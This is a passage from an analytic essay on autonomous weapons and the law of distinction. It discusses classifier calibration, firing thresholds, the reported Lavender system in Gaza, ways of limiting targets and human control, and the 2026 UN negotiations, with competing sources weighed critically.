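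Engineers can correct for this if they know the new base rate, but to find it they would have to count the fighters in the new village, which is roughly the job the army wanted the classifier to do. No simple correction exists if the signs change their meaning. For example, carrying a rifle is weaker evidence that someone is a fighter in a district where most households own one. Opponents also change their appearance and habits when they suspect what a system responds to, and frightened civilians may do the same, so the classifier can become miscalibrated even in a place where engineers checked it.

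Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, describe two hypothetical failures of this kind in systems that detect small drones rather than people. In one, a company trains and tests a radar program only on fixed-wing drones, and the program misses a drone with rotors at a public event. In the other, an army demands at least 85% accuracy, and the manufacturer reaches that figure with data from clear, dry weather and the help of an employee who manipulates the result. The system then triggers too early in a hailstorm. Janssens and Middeldorp conclude that the reliability of an accuracy figure matters more than its size, and they want developers to register how they will test a system before they test it.

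Registration would reveal that a test set lacked rotors or hail. It would help less with people, because the engineers also need to know who really was a fighter. A classifier is always calibrated against somebody's labels. If the labels come from Ruth, the stricter of the two lawyers who disagreed about the ammunition drivers, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that Ruth would call the driver a participant. Tom's labels could produce an equally well calibrated classifier that gives the same drivers different scores.

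### Choosing the threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't determine when to fire. Decision theory offers a way to choose. Let q be the probability that a person is a lawful target, W the cost of killing him if he is protected, and H the cost of holding fire if he is a lawful target. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − q)W and holding fire has an expected cost of qH, so attacking is the cheaper option when

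q > W / (W + H)

If killing a protected person is 99 times as bad as sparing a fighter, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 0.9, and if the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer would give about 0.91 if taken as a ratio of 10 to 1.

The formula also works in reverse. If an army attacked everyone the classifier flagged in the first village, based only on the flag, it would be acting on a 32% probability that each person was a fighter. The formula justifies that only if sparing a fighter is more than twice as bad as killing a non-combatant. Few commanders would say they believed this, but an engineer could commit them to it by leaving the threshold at a default setting.

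With a ratio of 99 to 1, a planner could accept one wrongly killed farmer in exchange for 99 fighters, but the law does not weigh lives this way. It weighs civilian deaths against military advantage only when they are incidental to an attack on a lawful target. The principle of distinction forbids making a civilian the object of attack, whatever the military advantage. A lawyer would call the farmer's death a mistake, perhaps an excusable one, and would ask what the attacker had done to avoid it.

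Defenders of the formula can reply that nobody in a war is certain, so everyone who fires has a threshold, whether or not it is written down. They are right that refusing to name a number doesn't remove the risk. They also have some support in the law, since on Melzer's account the certainty an attacker needs depends partly on the harm a wrong decision could do to either side.

But the formula leaves out the option of looking again, and attackers are legally required to do what is feasible to verify a target. Suppose one robot has a score of 0.99 and could have a drone take a closer look within a minute. Another has a score of 0.97, no further source of information, and soldiers under fire beside it. The first robot's attack may well be the unlawful one. A designer could improve the model by adding "wait and look" as a third choice with its own penalty, but the threshold would then change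 from one situation to the next.

The source of the probability matters too. If 99% of the men in a valley were fighters, a man picked there at random would have a 0.99 chance of being one. Most people would probably object to shooting him on that basis, because the attacker has learned nothing about him in particular. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised a similar puzzle about civil trials. If 1,000 people watched a rodeo and only 499 paid, each spectator probably sneaked in, but a court would be unlikely to order any of them to pay on that evidence alone. Bayes' rule combines the base rate and the evidence about the individual into one number, so a threshold on that number can't separate the two.

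### The doubt rule as a number

The law presumes that people of doubtful status are protected, but it doesn't set a probability threshold for doubt. Read literally, "doubt" would cover any probability below 1 that someone is a lawful target, and no robot or soldier could ever fire. A "more likely than not" standard would permit an attack on someone with a 49% chance of being a civilian, which leaves almost nothing of the presumption. Any workable threshold lies between these two.

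Melzer asks for as much certainty as the circumstances reasonably allow, and the US Department of Defense's phrase about good-faith assessments is no more precise. Neither gives a value for the threshold τ, which is in effect what the military lawyer was asking for when he complained that he couldn't tell commanders how much certainty would overcome the presumption.

Human Rights Watch (2024), in a legal and technical analysis of the Israeli army's digital tools, objects instead to scoring people at all. It argues that a tool that rates a whole population for suspicion creates presumptions that people are military targets, whereas the law presumes that they are civilians. This seems too strong as a criticism of all scoring, since a system could give nearly everyone a score close to zero and leave the legal presumption intact. The argument is much more persuasive when a high score is enough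 to put someone on a target list without further evidence.

The presumption governs how an attacker should treat a stranger while the stranger's status is in doubt. It therefore belongs in the rule that uses the score, though nobody has agreed on its numerical value there. A programmer who wrote it into Bayes' rule as a low starting probability would confuse what the attacker should believe with how the attacker should act. In the village with 200 fighters, the right starting probability that a stranger is a fighter is 20%, whatever the law presumes.

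### Lavender

During the war in Gaza, Israeli army officers reportedly set the confidence score at which a person became a potential target, as Human Rights Watch notes. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation carried out with the Israeli site Local Call, reports that the army used a program of that name to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the program learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and searched for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. Four of the officers said that it marked some 37,000 people.

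About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved the program for general use. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male.

The army disputes this account. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. The army denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target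 meets the legal definitions. UPI (2024) reported a few days later that an army spokesman had defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets before operations.

The evidence on both sides has limits. The officers are anonymous, and the army's statement describes procedures without showing that soldiers followed them. The Guardian and +972 reports don't have independent sources, because +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools. It based part of its description on a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a program that it believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens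 its systems to inspection.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, thinks the two accounts are largely compatible because the army describes what it designed the tools to do, while the officers describe how people used them in the first weeks of the war. The air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target, which is hurried, but the 20-second figure is for analysts. A former US military lawyer objected in a comment below the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that scholars should treat reports from unnamed sources with extreme caution. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the analysts took longer than 20 seconds.

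If the 90% figure is genuine, it estimates P(F | flag), because the staff checked people the program had already selected. It already accounts for the base rate, so applying Bayes' rule to it again would be a mistake. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. In a population of 2.3 million, that is roughly one in 600 of those who were not militants, a false-alarm rate most engineers would consider low, though it would be several times higher among adult men.

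The figure is also an average, and people far above the cut-off are more likely to be militants than people just above it. In an invented list of 1,000, 800 people might have a 96% chance of being militants and the other 200 only 66%, and a random sample would still average 90%. The average would fall if officers lowered the cut-off after the check. Elliott reports the newspapers' claim that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, widened the search criteria during the first weeks, though he doesn't say whether this was before or after the sample.

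Most importantly, the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, which is not the legal test. On Melzer's reading, a man who handles an armed group's money or propaganda remains a civilian. The army's own statement refers to members of an organized armed group and people who directly participate in hostilities, but Hamas also has political and administrative branches. The sample could count a clerk in one of those branches as a correct identification even if he was legally a civilian, so the legal error rate may have been well above 10%. The checkers presumably also relied on the army's intelligence files, in which case a false entry would have counted as confirmation.

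The training method makes errors harder to count. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2023 presentation described "positive unlabeled learning", in which a program receives examples of suspected members and data on many people whom nobody has classified. It has no confirmed non-members to learn from. Such a system might rely on indirect signs of membership. A book by the head of Unit 8200, which describes a similar machine without naming Lavender, suggests being in a messaging group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. In a war, people who have fled their homes would also change phones and addresses often.

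Mistakes at this stage also affect the proportionality test. Two of the officers said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked. When the marked man was not an operative, the attack had no military advantage to weigh against those deaths, but the calculation would have looked the same as for a real operative.

### Compared with what soldiers do

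A 10% error rate might still be better than relying on human judgment. The London Review of Books quotes an Israeli soldier who had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" and said that the machine "did it coldly". Arkin's case in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* rests on a similar comparison. He argues that if a robot can eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, using it would save lives and might even become a moral duty. A robot could hold its fire in doubtful cases, and it could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin says this tendency probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

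He attaches conditions that enthusiasts sometimes omit. He concedes that recognition is unsolved, and he would use robots only alongside soldiers, on narrow missions in wars between states. He explicitly excludes counterinsurgency, where most of the hard cases arise. He also supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards.

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is the US Army's 2006 mental health survey of troops in Iraq. The slides in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) include more of this evidence than his earlier article. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Troops who reported high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave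 unethically as those who reported low levels.

These answers are disturbing, but they concern attitudes and admitted conduct. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, which covers needlessly damaging property and hitting or kicking people. None of the results on the slides measures how often soldiers mistook civilians for fighters, so none can be compared with the 10% reported for Lavender.

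Measurements of identification errors are scarcer. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, collects some in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a long reply to critics of these weapons. He argues that the critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and they rely on rules of thumb that psychologists have shown to be unreliable.

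His most relevant evidence comes from laboratory studies in which people glimpse a man holding either a gun or a harmless object and must decide at once whether to shoot. Joshua Correll and his colleagues found that participants mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Participants needed less certainty before they shot a Black man, although the target's race did not affect how well they could tell a gun from a phone or a wallet. In the terms used here, they applied the same classifier to both groups but a lower threshold to Black men. In another study, American military cadets mistakenly shot at men holding tools more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress.

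This strongly supports Heller's view that human judgement is no gold standard. It also shows an advantage of an explicit threshold: an inspector can read τ in a program and check that it is the same for everybody, but cannot do this with a cadet. However, a classifier can learn the same prejudice from its labels, and the prejudice is harder to see in its scores. The experiments also tested snap decisions about objects in a laboratory, so they don't provide an error rate for soldiers in combat or for analysts with a week to study a file.

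Heller's figures for machines are weaker. He cites a commercial system that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, with 94.78% accuracy, and a security product that recognizes certain weapons with nearly 95% certainty. If the second figure meant that the product was right about 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, half the people it flagged in a crowd where one in 20 was armed would be unarmed. Heller warns about this kind of error. He cites a RAND scenario in which a commander destroys a white jeep with a black roof because it matches an intelligence report, without asking how many other cars nearby also match. A program that applied Bayes' rule would avoid the mistake if it had data on how common such jeeps were.

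Heller also argues that distinction requires less mind-reading than the critics suppose. A uniform makes someone a target whatever he is thinking, and a soldier surrenders by one of a few recognized acts, such as raising his hands or waving a white flag. This is a good answer for many cases in wars between states, but Heller accepts that it doesn't cover everything. He concedes that if children are playing with realistic toy guns and their mother's shouts are ambiguous, a person could understand the scene better than a machine, though he doubts that an exhausted recruit in battle would.

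Some critics reject the comparison altogether. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, held that a machine cannot give a decision to kill the gravity it deserves, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heller answers that the weapon decides nothing, because the people who choose what it will target have already made the decision. If Heller is right, whoever sets τ at 0.9 has decided to accept some wrongful deaths among people they have never seen. That would make the choice of threshold more serious than a technical setting, and it is a reason to ask who makes that choice and on what authority.

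Other replies accept the comparison but dispute how to make it. Human Rights Watch points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when other information contradicts it. An officer who would have questioned a colleague's hunch may approve a score of 90 without checking it, so the comparison should use the combined error rate of the officer and the machine. Machines' mistakes also repeat, because robots with the same software will all misjudge the same herder, while soldiers' blind spots differ.

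The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. In the book on target machines, the head of Unit 8200 complained that people were a "bottleneck" who could never produce enough targets per day. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts working by hand approve 100 targets and are wrong about 20 of them, while a machine produces 1,000 and is wrong about 100. The machine's error rate is half the analysts', but it marks five times as many people by mistake.

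## Replacing the category with narrower ones, or leaving it to people

A designer who cannot define "non-combatant", label it consistently or choose a threshold for it could have the machine recognize something narrower instead. Four proposals do this, and each leaves the remaining judgement to people, who may have to make it hours in advance or from far away.

| Proposal | What the machine must recognize | What people decide |
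|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | A kind of object, such as a military radar | Whether the likely harm to people nearby rules out an attack |
| Limit place and time | Its own position, the time and the target | Where and when few or no civilians will be present |
| Recognize only signs that forbid attack | Red crosses and similar signs | Everything about people who carry no sign |
| Leave classification to a person | Whatever it should show the operator | Whom or what to attack |

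An invented case shows how these approaches differ. An army's air-defence radar has broken down on a hill beside a road. Two soldiers and a civilian electrician who works for the manufacturer, all in overalls, are repairing it. A family of four is driving past. An enemy officer has a munition that could destroy the radar. The radar and the soldiers are lawful targets and the family is not. The electrician is probably protected too, unless his repair is part of a particular operation.

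### Weapons that attack only objects

With a limit on target types, the munition's rule no longer mentions non-combatants:

∀x (¬MilitaryRadar(x) → F attack(x))

Because the rule lets the munition attack only radars, it forbids aiming at any person, and the program never has to work out anyone's status. Recognizing a radar is the same sort of task as telling military from civilian aircraft, which Zurek and colleagues expected to be feasible soon. Nathan Wood, who leads a research group on military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction in wars between states often means recognizing objects such as tanks, jets and ammunition depots. He adds that the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or under development attack only equipment.

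Wood makes some of this recognition sound easier than it is. He says that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry electronic identification. But a military transport plane is about as fast as an airliner, and the crew of the USS Vincennes had speed and identification data when they shot down an airliner. Wood accepts that a missile that homes in on radar signals may hit a civilian radar station, and that some anti-tank weapons may mistake farm machinery for tanks. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, similarly warned the news agency AFP that a munition searching for an enemy radar may find one on infrastructure that civilians also use. Head Topics reposted the AFP story as *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*.

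The ICRC wants this kind of limit to become law. For the UN talks of August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under Additional Protocol I, an object can qualify as a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, provided that attacking it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The radar on the hill is military by nature. An airport radar that an air force has begun to share would qualify only through its use, so under the proposed rule a pilot might lawfully attack it but an autonomous weapon could not.

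The two rules are needed together. If fighters travel by motorcycle, an army could try to get around a ban on targeting people by building a weapon that targets motorcycles. Limiting targets to objects that are military by nature prevents this.

Some reasons for the ban would apply even if the weapons classified everyone correctly. Human Rights Watch objects that the weapons reduce people to data points. The UN human rights office has also warned that they could reach armed groups and criminal organizations unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

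In a war against insurgents with rifles and pick-up trucks, a limit to military objects leaves an autonomous weapon with almost nothing to attack. Supporters of the ICRC's rules would accept that result. What the limit can't do is remove the people who happen to be near an object. The officer still has to estimate the harm to civilians:

expected civilian deaths = Σ kᵢ · cᵢ

Here kᵢ is the probability that the strike kills person i, and cᵢ is the probability that this person is a protected civilian. Suppose the strike would kill each person beside the radar with probability 0.9 and each person in the car with probability 0.5. The soldiers add nothing to the total, the family adds 2, and the electrician adds 0.9 if he is certainly protected, which makes 2.9.

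The officer has to do this calculation, because the munition does none of it. That requires a value of c for the electrician, and the two lawyers who disagreed about the ammunition drivers might well disagree about him too. The officer therefore still has to apply the category to make the estimate, even though it is no longer in the weapon's rule.

While the broken radar is switched off, it sends no signal, so a munition that searches for signals won't find it. But the crew will switch it on to test the repair, when all three of them will probably be standing next to it.

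### Limits of place and time

The officer could also confine the munition to a small area around the hill, between two and four in the morning. Machines are good at keeping track of their position and the time, but the officer has the harder task of knowing who will be there.

Richard Moyes of the organization Article 36 describes what such a limit does. In an autonomous weapon, sensors produce data, software analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions hold. *Target profiles* (Moyes 2020) places this process inside an "envelope" of time and space in which no human takes part. Brehm notes that the people who plan the attack do not specify exactly when and where the weapon will use force. A small envelope keeps the strike close to what the planners knew when they launched it.

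The time limit works well for the family. Suppose a passing car is within range of the blast for 30 seconds. If 30 cars an hour use the road by day, an average of 30 × 30/3600, or 0.25, are in range at any moment. With four people in each car and the same 0.5 probability of death, the expected deaths on the road are 0.5. At night, with one car an hour, they fall to less than 0.02.

The electrician still adds 0.9, because an army that needs its radar will repair it at night. The figure for the road also depends on past traffic. If fighting breaks out nearby and people flee a town at three in the morning, 60 cars an hour may pass. The expected deaths on the road would then rise to 1, but the munition would still follow the same rule.

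Long missions make this worse. Gisel also pointed out that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. As an example of a relatively safe system, he gave the defences on warships that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, while sailors supervise without approving each shot. These defences are limited to targets with identifiable signatures and used on the high seas, where few civilians are likely to be in the way.

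The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, includes similar limits. Under it, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own. Capping the number of engagements limits the damage from a repeated error. If the munition mistakes a weather radar for a military one, a cap of one engagement means it destroys only that radar and not every similar one in the district.

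### Whether the weapon or its user must distinguish

Limits on objects, places and times all rely on the officer to protect civilians, and some critics doubt that this is enough. They argue that a weapon unable to tell protected people from lawful targets is indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful. Additional Protocol I gives them some support, because its definition of indiscriminate attacks includes those that use a means of combat "which cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Suchman's argument also gives them some support, because if the law presupposes awareness of the situation, a weapon that chooses its targets without any seems to lack something the law requires.

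Wood replies to these critics that distinction regulates how people use weapons. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, but nobody calls it indiscriminate. The user of an autonomous weapon should ask what it does reliably, what it does badly, and whether it is likely to strike civilians where it will be used. The answers may rule out one deployment and permit another. The expert group's December draft agrees with him that people bear the duty, placing the obligations of humanitarian law on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

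Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker could drop a bomb that destroys the building and kills everyone in it, or send a small armed drone that recognizes uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would probably shoot three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood supposes that the importance of the target would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. He concludes that sending the drone does not breach the principle of distinction, because the attacker directs it at the command centre. He also concludes that choosing the bomb would be illegal when the drone would do less harm.

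The comparison of deaths is persuasive, but the claim about what the attack is directed at is weaker. The bomb kills a secretary because she is in the building it destroys, whereas the drone leaves the building standing and shoots her because it has classified her as a soldier. It is odd to call this an attack on a command centre when the drone aims only at people.

Wood answers that a drone cannot attack anybody in the legal sense, because an attack is an act and the machine only executes a process that its user started. But if everything the drone does belongs to the user's act, that act includes aiming at roughly half the civilians in the building, and the user knew this beforehand. Perhaps the law should still permit it, given the alternative, but it isn't obvious that the law already treats these deaths like deaths from a blast.

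Both sides would probably condemn releasing the same drone in a village for a week. Wood concedes that an autonomous weapon with no limits on time or area could present grave risks. They dispute whether the law prohibits the weapon itself or only that use of it. The difference matters in practice because a government can inspect a design before any war begins, while a limit on use depends on what each officer knows about the hill, the road and the weapon's errors.

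For insurgencies, where fighters look like everyone else, Wood suggests a narrower category. The machine would treat everybody as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that someone was taking part in the fighting, for instance by aiming a weapon at friendly troops. He admits that it would miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by telephone, and people who plant bombs. Missing them is a military disadvantage but leaves civilians no worse off. He also thinks the rule is unlikely to pick out anyone the law protects, which seems too optimistic. On Melzer's account, a villager who points a gun at a soldier to stop him looting remains protected, yet a camera would record him aiming a weapon at friendly troops, which is Wood's own example of taking part in the fighting.

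He also relies on the Rendulic rule, a principle from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge a soldier by the information reasonably available to him at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream, but the pilot of a fast aircraft cannot, so the law expects less of the pilot. This raises again the worry that an army could reduce its duties by fitting cheaper cameras. The duty to choose the least harmful feasible means partly addresses this, because an officer who has a better drone at hand must consider using it, but that requirement doesn't apply to an army that never bought the better drone.

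### Recognizing only what forbids an attack

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, propose that a weapon should recognize only signs that an attack would be wrong. People would still choose the targets, and the weapon would call off the strike if it detected, for example, a protective emblem, a protected place or a signal of surrender. They call this "minimally just" AI, as opposed to AI that would also assess which attacks are right.

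The logic is attractive. If O(x) means that a person has ordered a strike on x, the weapon carries it out only when

O(x) ∧ ¬Sign(x)

Adding a condition to an existing order can only reduce the number of strikes. When the camera misses a red cross, the result is the same as it would have been without the camera. When it detects a red cross that isn't there, the army usually loses a chance to strike a target. The designers also have a fairly clear standard for what counts as a red cross, but not for what counts as a "non-combatant".

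The munition would still strike the radar, though, because neither the electrician nor the family carries a sign. If an ambulance with a red cross had been passing, the munition would have turned away and spared everyone on the hill, but most protected people in a war are ordinary civilians without any emblem. Suppose a set of strikes endangers protected people, 2% of whom are close to a sign, and the camera detects 95% of the signs. The system would spare 1.9% of the endangered people, and perfect recognition would raise that only to 2%.

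If officers ordered 2% more strikes because the new munition seemed safer, the extra strikes would cancel this small gain. Officers may also take the absence of a sign as evidence that a strike is lawful, which is the same mistake as treating an unmarked ambulance as a target. The formula avoids this mistake only if O(x) comes from someone who has examined the target without relying on the camera.

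Designers could add more signs, such as a child-sized figure or a family car. Each addition would protect more people but would also bring back the problems with proxies, because fighters drive family cars too.

The ICRC's digital emblem project extends the idea to computers. A hospital's server would carry a digital marker that anyone could check for before attacking it over a network. This could help in a case like the volunteer who leaves an AI system to attack a network for days, since software can read a digital marker more reliably than a camera can find a dusty red cross on a roof. But the marker would identify protected machines, so it would not make the volunteer himself easier to classify.

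Sharkey thought recognition would be easier if all combatants wore radio tags. Tagging every civilian instead would be unwise, because anyone who had lost a tag or never received one would look like a target. This would reverse the legal presumption of civilian status.

### An operator who sees the machine's label

The officer could instead have the munition send pictures to an operator, who decides whether to strike. This would help at the radar, where the operator may notice the car and wait half a minute for it to pass. He will have more trouble with the electrician, who wears the same overalls as the soldiers, although he can ask someone who might know.

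How much the operator contributes depends on when he comes in. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) distinguish five levels of control, here in their order from most human control to least:

1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it.
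5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement.

Their default policy calls for one of the top two levels, with specific rules for exceptions.

At level 1, the operator studies the whole hill. At level 3, the software may send him a picture cropped to the radar, with the caption "three combatants" and a request for approval. He still makes the final decision, but he makes it without seeing the car outside the frame, relying on what the software selected and described.

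Suppose the software wrongly labels 10 of every 100 protected people as lawful targets, and an operator working alone would make the same number of mistakes. If a strike requires both to agree and their mistakes are independent, only 1 of the 100 is in danger. If the operator always accepts the label, 10 are in danger, the same as with no operator. Any real operator is somewhere between these two cases, and the officers who spoke of 20-second checks on Lavender's output described something close to the second.

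Designers can improve on this by showing the operator the full picture and having him record his own judgement before he sees the label. That takes time, and armies often buy these machines to save time. If the enemy jams the link to the operator, the munition must either abandon the attack or act on its own labels.

### What governments have agreed

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Sari (2026), a paper on how autonomous weapons select targets, still cites the version of 25 January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines an operator as a person. They need not approve each target, because the directive allows weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them.

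It does require a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or request further instructions. It does not ban weapons that select people as targets, but senior officials must approve them before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The expert group's December 2025 draft contained most of the ideas discussed above. Under the draft, states should keep an autonomous weapon within a defined perimeter, restrict it to military objects, make sure someone can deactivate it in time, and take steps against automation bias. The draft also forbade using such a weapon to attack civilians, but it did not define a civilian. It used "should" for most of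 these measures, so a state that ignored them would not clearly have broken a rule.

In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly had asked the treaty's members to work towards completing the group's text "with a view to future negotiations". The group changed the draft before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting the following week, at which the chair said that the adopted text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The December wording therefore does not reliably show what states accepted.

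According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair recorded the group's understanding that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people limit it to a type of target and it chooses targets within that type. The position is different if the people planning the attack have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. A munition ordered to find any military radar near the hill would therefore fall under the text, but one that an officer sends against a particular group of radars he has identified might not.

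Governments also disagree about what human control means. Türkiye told the same session that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control. Under either position, a state could accept the text and still let a munition strike the radar without anyone looking at the road.

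The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 and gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. It also pointed to the 163 states that had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.
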